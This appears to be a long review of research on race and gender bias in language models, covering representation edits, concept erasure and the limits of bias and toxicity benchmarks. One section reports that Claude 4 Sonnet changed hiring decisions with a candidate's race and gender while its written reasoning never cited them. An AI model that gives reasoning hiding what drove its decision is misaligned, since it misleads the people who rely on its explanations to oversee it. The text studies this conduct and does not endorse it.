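The table shows the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the share of candidates they accepted, in percent. Each cell gives the figures before and after the edit.

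| Model | MMLU | Accepted, simple setting | Accepted, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 / 79.8 | 86.9 / 85.5 | 39.7 / 32.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 / 75.2 | 95.2 / 94.9 | 79.6 / 79.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 / 76.2 | 92.8 / 94.6 | 83.1 / 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 / 69.5 | 85.6 / 84.9 | 53.5 / 67.0 |

MMLU scores fell by less than half a point for Mistral and Gemma 2, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models. In early trials, setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint worked for Mistral and Gemma 2 but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect this is because Gemma 3's activations are unusually large.

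Acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points in the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct. In the realistic setting, the rate rose by 13.5 points for Gemma 3 12B and fell by 6.8 points for Mistral. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to bias correction, but that cannot explain all of Gemma's increase. Raising one group's rate to match the other's raises the average by half the gap, which is 6 points for a gap of 12. The edit must also have made Gemma 3 12B more likely to accept candidates in general. An employer who wanted to interview a fixed share of candidates would have to adjust for this. The study also didn't test whether the edited models still picked the strongest applicants.

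### Colleges instead of names

Removing names from résumés is a common safeguard, but other details can still reveal a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White and in the same cities. The open models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. The edit also reduced this preference, even though its race direction came from other texts that signalled race more explicitly.

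This is good evidence that the direction represents more than a list of names, but weaker evidence that race caused the whole gap, since the colleges also differ in prestige. The researchers argue that a race edit would not have closed a gap caused by something else. Comparing the edit with edits along random directions would strengthen that argument, because changing every token and layer might also shrink gaps by disrupting the model in general.

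Other details can also reveal an applicant's ethnicity or gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymous résumés for Singapore. Models could infer ethnicity from the listed languages alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. Asking the models for explanations sometimes amplified the bias, although it removed the gap in one setting that Karvonen and Marks tested.

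### Written reasoning leaves race and gender out

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal a biased decision. Karvonen and Marks tested this on Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

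In one case, the model evaluated the same résumé, from an IT specialist with a military background, under two names. It described the experience as transferable and recommended an interview for Tamika Williams, but cited the government background and the résumé's dated format as reasons to reject Todd Baker.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same résumés on seven models and added invented loan and university applications. A language model suggested attributes that might affect the decisions, and the researchers compared decisions on versions of each application with and without them. They counted a bias as unmentioned if the models' reasoning mentioned the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

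In hiring, Arcuschin and colleagues found unmentioned preferences for female candidates in five models and for Black candidates in five, mostly of 3 to 5 points. The gender and race biases in the other two tasks also favoured women and minorities. The researchers think the gaps are smaller than in the earlier study because all the models they tested reasoned before answering. Models also differed in how often they mentioned such attributes. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, and GPT-4.1 in 6%. The study confirms the bias that Karvonen and Marks found, but it did not test their edit.

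### Why one edit carried over and the other did not

The two methods differ in almost every respect, and neither study varied the differences one at a time.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion parameters |
| Groups | four races | two races, two genders |
| Source of the directions | one prompt format per task | scenarios on many subjects |
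| Method | training on swapped decisions | difference of group averages |
| Dimensions edited | 500 or 1,000 | 2 |
| Place | last token, one layer | every token, every layer |

The number of dimensions probably matters. Editing a quarter of the hidden state is bound to affect things other than race, and the random projections show how easily this breaks a small model. The training text is another likely cause. A search run on only one prompt format can find a subspace that works only with that format, while averaging over varied scenarios tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to each one. Editing every token and layer also prevents the model from reading the name again, as Gemma seems to have done.

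Race may also be harder to capture with a single direction than the success on résumés suggests. *Tracing the Latent Threads* compared different ways clinical notes reveal a patient's race. In Llama 3.1 8B, direct statements that a patient was Black led to words such as "African" and "black", while indirect clues, such as a language or country of origin, led to "Haiti" and "Caribbean". A direction fitted to one kind of clue may therefore miss part of the other. This is consistent with the trouble Nguyen and Tan had when they moved from names to stated race, but not with the success with colleges.

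Finally, Karvonen and Marks tested their edit only on IT résumés, not on loans, admissions or medical decisions. Going from short synthetic scenarios to full résumés is still a large change of format.

### In medicine, an instruction worked better

Ahsan and Wallace compared a fairness instruction with an internal edit in Gemma 2 models. The edit changed sparse autoencoder features instead of directions. In the simplest task, when asked to invent patients with cocaine abuse, the model made 88% of them Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and switching off the feature associated with Black patients lowered it to 46%.

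Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race instead worked better than switching off race features when the models had to judge real hospital notes or decide whether a patient should get pain medication. The researchers gave each model two versions of each case, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient, and compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes". Switching off seven race features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one changed nothing in three of five tests. In the other two it reduced the difference only slightly, for example from 0.51 to 0.46 for the risk of uterine fibroids. The instruction reduced the difference substantially in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

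Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more entangled with medical concepts in realistic notes than in invented patients. The edit may also have been too narrow, since it switched off a few features and left the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Nobody has tried the affine edit on these tasks, so the result is stronger evidence against removing individual race features than against internal edits in general. It also shows that a fairness instruction can work better than an edit when the instruction suits the task.

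### Hiring and lending tests from 2026

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of invented candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same qualifications and applied for the same real job opening. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and male names by 1.9. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or a preference for Black names of at most 3.0 points. Most of these later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant racial or gender gap.

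These gaps are smaller than those in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests, perhaps because these prompts gave only the company, job title, location and date of the opening. Gao and colleagues suggest that training after 2023 first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. If so, whether an edit is needed depends on the model, and an edit that once corrected a bias could become unnecessary.

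Mortgage decisions show a different pattern. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 8,373 real applications from mostly minority neighbourhoods or areas with many Asian residents. Each model judged every application twice, once unchanged and once with the neighbourhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area, while the applicant's finances stayed the same. Three of the models rejected the original version more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York with Llama 3.1 8B.

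Fairness instructions again had inconsistent effects. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Reminding Qwen2.5 7B of the law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8. The prompts did not use the models' chat format, which may have weakened the instructions. They also lacked credit scores, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a complete application.

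A model can also treat groups unequally while rejecting them at the same rate. Mistral 7B rejected both versions about equally often, but among rejected applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White ones. An applicant can't learn from that reason what to fix. A test that compares only acceptance rates, as both studies of internal edits did, would not detect this difference.

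*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* also examines mortgages, but uses names instead of neighbourhoods. Gemma 3 12B approved 27.3% of applications with White names and 27.1% of otherwise identical ones with Black names. When the researchers added up to 40 times the average difference between the model's representations of the two groups to its middle layers, almost all approvals for White names turned into rejections. Pushing in the opposite direction had little effect. A name by itself would produce a far smaller change, so the experiment shows that race information can affect the decision, but not that it normally does.

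Llama 3.1 8B's racial bias varied by task. The model favoured Black names by 3.0 points in the hiring test of Gao and colleagues, treated Black and White names equally in the mortgage test of *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, and rejected applications from minority neighbourhoods 12 points more often in the test of Agarwal and colleagues. An edit based on names might not affect the last bias, because the prompt describes the neighbourhood with a percentage.

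Many employers and lenders cannot edit a model's representations themselves. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese résumés, notes that this requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give to customers of their commercial models. Unless the provider applies an edit for them, those customers have to rely mainly on instructions and on removing details from applications.

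## Is the removed information really gone?

An edit can narrow a hiring gap and still leave race or gender detectable in the hidden states. Linear methods usually leave this information behind, and a small neural network can often recover it even when linear classifiers cannot. Newer non-linear methods remove most of what remains, but they also remove some useful information. Researchers have tested only one of these newer methods on text that a language model writes freely, and the version that kept the text fluent shifted the hidden states without erasing anything from them.

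### Edited word vectors still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) made the classic objection in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They examined the word vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had edited, as well as GN-GloVe vectors, which are trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate so that users can drop it. They excluded words gendered by definition, such as "queen", and ranked the rest by how far their unedited vectors extended along the he–she direction. Each cell below compares ordinary vectors with the debiased ones.

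| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with gender when an algorithm sorts the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Accuracy of a non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words and tested on 4,000 others | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

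After the edit, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Subtracting one direction out of 300 barely changes the distances between most words. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such methods mostly hide bias. They worry less about analogies than about classifiers. A résumé classifier could learn to prefer some stereotyped words and extend that preference to similar words without ever seeing "he" or "she".

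A linear classifier could also have separated the words in the clustering result, because the algorithm assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, which divides the space with a flat boundary. The ten word pairs gave a direction that separates "he" from "she", but not the one that separates "captain" from "receptionist". Methods like INLP and LEACE avoid this mistake by computing their directions from the stereotyped words or texts themselves.

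### Equal averages can hide different spreads

LEACE gives all groups the same average hidden state, but it does not make them alike in any other respect.

Suppose one coordinate is −1 or 1 in texts about women and −3 or 3 in texts about men, with the two values in each group equally likely. Both groups average zero, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. Logistic regression gives it no weight and is right half the time. But the square of the coordinate is always 1 for women and 9 for men, so it identifies the group every time.

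A transformer can do this too. Two simple feed-forward neurons are enough:

max(0, h − 2) + max(0, −h − 2)

The sum is 0 for every text about a woman and 1 for every text about a man. A hidden state can therefore pass a linear test even though the next layer can still fully recover the group.

### A choice among several words can reveal the group

A linearly erased concept may still be recoverable from a model's word predictions, even when the edit comes after the last layer. Only a linear step remains at that point, in which each word's score is a dot product with the hidden state. Earlier work, including the INLP paper, had assumed that such a step could not recover the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* that this argument fails because picking the most likely of several words is not a linear operation, even though the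 scores are linear.

Their example has four clusters, one in each quadrant. Here it is with numbers and a vocabulary of four words:

| Text about | Hidden state | Most likely word | Its output vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman | (2, 2) | A | (1, 1) |
| a man | (−2, 2) | B | (−1, 1) |
| a woman | (−2, −2) | C | (−1, −1) |
| a man | (2, −2) | D | (1, −1) |

Women and men both average (0, 0), and every word has the same average score for both groups. Yet in each case the matching word scores 4 and the others score 0, 0 and −4, so the matching word has a probability of 96%. A reader who sees A or C can conclude that the text is about a woman.

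Ravfogel and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that gender can't be recovered from the predictions of a linear classifier with only two possible outputs. Guessing gender from such a prediction amounts to using another two-output linear classifier, and the erasure already prevents all of those from predicting gender.

They tested both cases on BERT's vectors for short biographies, after RLACE had reduced the accuracy of linear gender prediction to within two points of always guessing the larger group. They trained one linear classifier to sort the biographies under arbitrary labels and another to guess gender from the label alone. Four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. But they had trained the first classifier to assign labels that reveal gender. In the two-label case, classifiers trained to predict professions revealed much less about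 gender than classifiers trained to reveal it. The experiment therefore shows that a choice among many words can restore an erased concept, but not that a language model's vocabulary normally does so.

### Other tokens and proxies

A text generator has more ways to recover a concept than a classifier that receives a single edited vector. Its later layers are non-linear, and attention can retrieve the same cue from unedited tokens. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) placed their edit after the last layer because later attention partly undid edits to earlier layers. The work on toxicity also showed that other neurons can write along a direction after an edit has silenced the most obvious ones.

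Proxies are harder to deal with because they are often legitimate information. A college can suggest a candidate's race, although the edit by Karvonen and Marks reduced the preference for historically Black colleges. Dialect is another proxy. Several erasure studies use DIAL, a collection of tweets whose "race" labels are guessed from whether the writer uses African-American or Standard American English, so erasing race from the tweets' vectors means erasing dialect. Saillenfest (2026) warns in *MUtE* that removing one protected attribute may lead a model to rely more on unprotected proxies.

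Toxicity also has proxies, such as a prompt's topic. When Simai and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics, the topic alone predicted whether a prompt was toxic with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. An edit that made toxicity completely unpredictable would also have to remove some information about the topic.

### Erasing a concept at every layer

Concept scrubbing, the layer-by-layer procedure from *LEACE*, should stop attention from restoring a concept. INLP can't do this, because removing so many directions at several layers turns the output into gibberish. The table adds five models to the earlier result for LLaMA 7B and shows how many bits each model needs per byte of text after losing linear information about parts of speech. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

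| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | LEACE at every layer | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

If a token averages four bytes, LLaMA 7B's increase from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 7 to about 120. The two largest Pythia models performed worse than a model that ignores context and uses only token frequencies. Removing random directions did little harm, so the damage comes from losing grammatical information and whatever else the edit removed with it.

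Scrubbing is still linear, so it doesn't remove differences in spread like the one above. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used it to erase grammatical relations from models for translation and for turning sentences into logical formulas. The study concludes that non-linear remnants should be negligible, partly because linear classifiers found almost nothing afterwards, but linear classifiers would miss such remnants.

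Belrose and colleagues called for tests on concepts much narrower than parts of speech that measure how the model's behaviour changes. They also doubted that anyone could hide a concept from every non-linear classifier without destroying other information, unless they knew in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, they noted, a hidden state could contain the concept in encrypted form.

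### How much can perfect erasure keep?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates the most information that can survive if no classifier of any kind can recover the group:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

X is the original vector, Z is the edited vector, and A is the group. The left side is the information Z keeps about X, and the right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once the group is known. Perfect erasure must therefore remove at least as much information as the original vector carries about the group.

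An edit can reach this limit if the groups' distributions are the same apart from a relabelling of the vectors. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors and that no vector occurs in both groups. The edit pairs each vector from one group with an equally common vector from the other and gives both the same code.

This keeps as much information as possible, but not necessarily the useful part. In the earlier example, there are equal numbers of women and men, and 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are doctors. Identifying one of the four combinations takes 1.72 bits on average, and perfect erasure can keep at most 0.72. To reach that limit, the edit has to give the two common cases, female nurses and male doctors, the same code, and the two rare cases, female doctors and male nurses, another. The code then reveals neither gender nor profession.

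In tests on artificial data, the paper's method reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched. LEACE and INLP left some information about the concept behind, and earlier non-linear methods lost most of the other information. The researchers also erased gender from GloVe vectors and religion from OpenAI's vectors for online comments, then trained a toxicity classifier on the edited comment vectors. Its scores depended less on religion and were almost as accurate as before. The researchers did not test the method on a model that generates text.

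### Three non-linear methods from 2026

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes Obliviator, a method that trains a series of small networks to remove group information from a vector. It measures how strongly smooth functions of the vector vary with the group label and adds up the strengths of these relationships. With suitable functions, the sum is zero only if the vector and group are statistically independent. Each round reduces the sum while preserving information about the original vector and, if available, the task label. Earlier kernel methods mapped vectors into one fixed non-linear space and erased the group linearly there, so classifiers that were non-linear in that space could still recover it.

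Before Obliviator, the best competing method left gender or race predictable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned. Akbari and colleagues brought prediction close to chance with Obliviator. The loss in task accuracy was smaller for vectors from more capable models and larger when the sample was skewed, for example when 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. A stereotype is often a skew of this kind, so the method is likely to reduce accuracy most in the cases where people most want to use it.

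MUtE uses a classifier to predict each vector's group, then applies that group's own reversible transformation. If the prediction is wrong, the vector gets the wrong transformation. Over many steps, the transformations bring both groups towards the same bell-shaped distribution. The first step mostly shifts each group as a whole, which should place the vector for a female nurse near the one for a male nurse instead of the one for a male doctor.

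The method by Simai and colleagues uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector into a code and rebuild it. The second network also receives the group label, so the code does not have to contain it. Training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × dependence between the code and the group

The researchers prove that perfect rebuilding and perfect independence together would remove only information about the group. The proof assumes that the group is independent of everything worth keeping, which is false wherever gender and profession are correlated.

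The table shows results for BERT's vectors of short biographies, with non-linear classifiers guessing gender. Always guessing the more common gender in these biographies is right 53.7% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | at least 99% | about 80% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
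| MUtE | about 54% | 70% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues, who compared it with their own method. The MUtE figures come from Saillenfest, who used a standard network from a software library to predict gender. Simai and colleagues warn that such networks can understate how much information remains when they have the usual single hidden layer. On tweets, MUtE lowered the accuracy of sentiment prediction from 75.8% to 71.0%.

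Further checks show that some information survives. If MUtE's vectors contained nothing about gender, a classifier would predict each profession equally often for women and men. The measured difference fell only from 0.572 to 0.391, so the vectors must still carry gender information that the first test missed. Simai and colleagues tested whether the autoencoder's vectors were statistically independent of race, using 20 separate samples of tweets from each of two datasets. The test detected no remaining link with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it detected one in 13 of the 20 samples from one dataset and 10 of the 20 from the other. The autoencoder also left gender predictable with about 63% accuracy in vectors from LLaMA 3.2 1B.

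### Do they work when a model writes?

The Obliviator experiments involve only classifiers. MUtE has a limited test on text, in which Saillenfest changed the gender in vectors of 628 short biographies and used a separate model to turn the vectors back into sentences. Of the gendered words in the results, 85% matched the new gender, compared with 65% for the better of two earlier linear methods. A linear approximation of MUtE reached 92%. Other details also changed. In one biography, a college's location changed from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. The test involved rewriting finished texts from their vectors, and it swapped gender instead of erasing it.

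Simai and colleagues did edit a model during generation. They trained the autoencoder on the final hidden states of Qwen2.5 7B, with toxicity as the group label, and had the model continue 1,000 prompts by 20 tokens each. Replacing every hidden state with its rebuilt, non-toxic version raised perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807. With a larger code, perplexity rose only to 10.9, and the toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.050.

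The version that worked better keeps the original hidden state h and adds only the difference between two rebuilt versions:

h′ = h + β (non-toxic version − toxic version)

| Edit to Qwen2.5 7B | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| Same vector added to every hidden state | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 |
| Autoencoder difference, β = 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
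| Autoencoder difference, β = 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |

At β = 1, the autoencoder reduces toxicity only slightly more than a constant vector does, though it harms fluency less. Because h stays in the sum, the proof about perfect erasure does not apply to this version. Nobody has yet shown near-complete non-linear erasure in a model that still generates text as well as before.

### Can behaviour improve while the information remains?

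Defenders of simpler edits can reply that a model's output matters more than what a classifier can find in its hidden states. The constant-vector result in the table supports this view. Adding the same vector to every hidden state cut toxicity by more than half, even though it removes no information, since a new classifier only needs a different threshold.

Simai and colleagues tested this more directly with gender in Llama 2 7B. They edited the final hidden states of biographies to make the model prefer words of the other gender, then trained new classifiers to guess the original gender from the edited states.

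| Edit | Prefers words of the new gender | Original gender guessed correctly | Profession guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Shift between group averages | 81.4% | 93.8% | 56.2% |
| Added vector | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| Autoencoder | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

The two simple edits changed the model's preference in most cases but made the original gender easier to detect, probably because they move women's and men's hidden states in opposite directions and so add a new difference between them. Only the autoencoder hid much of the original gender, but it also lost some information about profession.

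The reply therefore holds only while the part of the model that reads the hidden states is not retrained. In the biography experiment from *LEACE*, the edit narrowed the gap in how often a classifier recognised women's and men's professions, and weakened the correlation between that gap and the share of women in a profession from 0.87 to 0.39. But retraining the classifier restored about two thirds of the gap that the edit had removed, while changing accuracy by less than one point. An employer who trained a new ranking classifier on edited hidden states would run the same risk of restoring the bias, even if the text generator had become less biased.

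## How far can the tests of bias, toxicity and capability be trusted?

The tests can show that an edit changed a model, but no single score can show that the model is now fair, harmless and undamaged. A stereotype score can improve because the model has become worse at English, and a toxicity score can fall because the model avoids mentioning gay people. A capability score can stay the same even though the model no longer writes coherently.

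### How damage can improve a stereotype score

Random choice gives a perfect stereotype score of 50%, so Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, combined that score with the language score, their check with nonsensical sentences. With s as the stereotype score, the result is the ICAT score (idealized context association test):

ICAT = language score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

An ideal model scores 100, a model that always prefers the stereotype scores 0, and a model that chooses at random scores 50. The table applies the formula to StereoSet gender scores from earlier sections. The Llama 3.2 3B edit is the one from Lin and colleagues' comparison that switched off feed-forward neurons.

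| Model | Stereotype score | Language score | ICAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 72.3 | 95.8 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3 8B with Self-Debias | 65.5 | 55.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unedited | 82.4 | 97.7 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, neurons off | 44.7 | 66.4 | 59.4 |

ICAT correctly penalises Self-Debias, which left Llama 3 barely able to recognise nonsense. But it also ranks random choice above the unedited Llama 3.2, and it gives the neuron edit 25 extra points although the edit removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over chance on the language score. ICAT also cannot detect damage that the language score misses. For example, in the comparison by Meade and colleagues, INLP raised GPT-2's gender ICAT from 68 to 73 while perplexity rose by 41%.

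Some studies use the name ICAT for a different calculation. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) counts how often a model picks each of three options, two of which are sensible. A model choosing at random then picks a sensible option two thirds of the time, which gives an ICAT of 67 instead of 50. Comparing the two component scores is safer than comparing the combined one.

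A stereotype score near 50% can hide strong biases that cancel out. If a model always chose the stereotype for nurses and always rejected it for engineers, its average over the two would be 50%.

### Faulty test items

The items in bias benchmarks are often flawed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and colleagues audited StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. They found items that did not express a recognisable stereotype, items with grammatical errors, and pairs of sentences that differed in more than the group or attribute under test. They concluded that it is often unclear what the benchmarks measure.

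A model's choices on StereoSet can reflect more than bias. In one example, the model has to complete "Girls tend to be more … than boys" with "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" or "fish". Since "more soft" is awkward English for "softer", a fluent model may prefer "determined" regardless of any bias about girls. Another item follows "He is an Arab from the Middle East" with either a sentence about a terrorist with bombs or "He is a pacifist". These two continuations differ in length, tone and vocabulary as well as in what they imply about Arabs.

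Differences in tone matter especially for toxicity edits. Nadeem and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on their items and found that 41% of the stereotyped options were negative, compared with 33% of the anti-stereotyped ones. An edit that only made a model less likely to write negative text could therefore lower the model's stereotype score a little.

Crowd workers in the United States wrote StereoSet's items, and the researchers kept those on which at least three of five other workers agreed about which option was the stereotype. This confirms that the stereotypes are familiar to Americans, but the sentences may still differ in other ways. Coverage is also uneven, with 149 terms for race but only 12 for religion. A quarter of the terms went into the development set, so a religion score from that set may depend on about three terms.

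### Does bias inside a model predict bias in its use?

Lowering the bias measured in a model's representations may not make applications fairer, though many studies assume it will. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, 2020) compared scores on WEAT, the association test for word vectors, with differences between groups in an application's recall (the share of true cases it recognised) and precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right). Across several tasks and languages, WEAT scores and these differences rose together only in very restricted settings. In many cases, there was no correlation or a negative one.

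Part of the mismatch came from comparing different biases. A WEAT test on careers and family may not predict how a system handles pronouns for plumbers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. WEAT scores then correlated moderately to strongly with bias on WinoBias, but still hardly correlated with bias in hate speech detection.

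*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that results depend on the dataset. Earlier work had reported that one internal measure of gender bias correlated strongly with bias in an application, but that work computed both on the same dataset. When computed on WinoBias sentences instead, the internal measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias.

An internal score can be useful when it closely matches the application, but it can't prove that a model is unbiased. In the 2024 study, word vectors with a WEAT score of exactly zero still left a gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias, on a scale from 0 to 1. This evidence comes mainly from word vectors and classifiers, so the mismatch may be larger or smaller in text generators. But there is little reason to expect it to disappear, so someone who plans to use an edited model for hiring should test its hiring decisions.

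### How RealToxicityPrompts scores a model

To build RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API to score the toxicity of sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, and took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They split each sentence in half. A model is given the first half and continues it, typically for 20 tokens, and Perspective API scores only the continuation.

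The classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and other news sites, and it is less reliable on text from a language model. When three of the researchers judged texts themselves, they agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 GPT-2 texts.

The short continuations cause errors too. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021) noticed that cutting a text after a fixed number of tokens can split the last word and leave "ass" at the end, which the classifier may take for an insult. They also found that 20 tokens were often too few to judge, and that longer continuations tended to improve agreement with human raters.

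Perspective's scores also changed over time without clear notice. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the original prompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic ones, down from 21,744 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). They also rescored texts that other researchers had generated with a detoxified model called UDDIA. Its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the texts were the same. On HELM, a public leaderboard, rescoring moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd.

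A new edit can therefore appear to beat an old one just because its researchers used a later version of the classifier. Scores from different papers should be compared with caution even when the prompts match. On the 1,199 hardest prompts, unedited GPT-2 Medium scored 0.453 in Lee and colleagues' study, 0.480 in the ProFS paper and 0.543 in Singh and colleagues' study. These differences are as large as the effect of some edits, and could come from the classifier or from how the model sampled its text.

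Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it. After that, nobody will be able to use it to score a new model or check an old result. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) released its scores for 5.9 million texts as a historical record. For new studies, they recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed version numbers.

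### Detoxification can suppress minority speech

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium and measured perplexity on harmless tweets. One of them, PPLM, leaves the weights unchanged and uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the hidden states as the model generates text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

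Detoxification also made models worse at handling African American English. The unedited model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in this dialect as on equivalent White-aligned tweets. GeDi, which combines GPT-2's predictions with those of a second model, raised this ratio to nearly 400 at its strongest setting. Crowd workers found that, after African American English prompts, all the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject.

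The problem comes from the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark harmless sentences as offensive, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words for those groups appear disproportionately often in toxic examples. A classifier learns both patterns, and a direction computed from its weights or from the same comments may reflect them too. The problem is therefore relevant to methods such as AurA, although Xu and colleagues didn't test any method that projects out a direction.

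Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained a new copy using their strongest filter, which removed web documents that Perspective had scored above 0.05. The original model predicted texts about male and female actors equally well. The filtered model was worse on both, especially on texts about women. Among the ethnic groups, its predictions worsened most on texts about Hispanic Americans.

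Human raters disagreed with the classifier most after strong detoxification, when they considered most of the texts that the classifier still scored as highly toxic harmless. Of the filtered model's texts with a score above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might therefore have removed more mentions of gay people but hardly any insults.

The researchers also compared automatic and human ratings of the text the models wrote after tweets in each dialect. The automatic figure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations counts as toxic, while the human figure is an average over 100 samples.

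| Model and rating | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Original, automatic | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Filtered, automatic | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Original, human | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Filtered, human | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The models' text got higher automatic toxicity scores after African American English prompts, but the differences in human ratings were within the margin of error.

#### Have newer classifiers solved this?

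Newer evaluations still find these errors. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged harmless texts about minorities and replies that argued against hate, but missed hateful messages in coded language.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran the open classifier toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.279 and 0.148, respectively. This is weak evidence of unfairness because the tweets had different content, and some may have been toxic.

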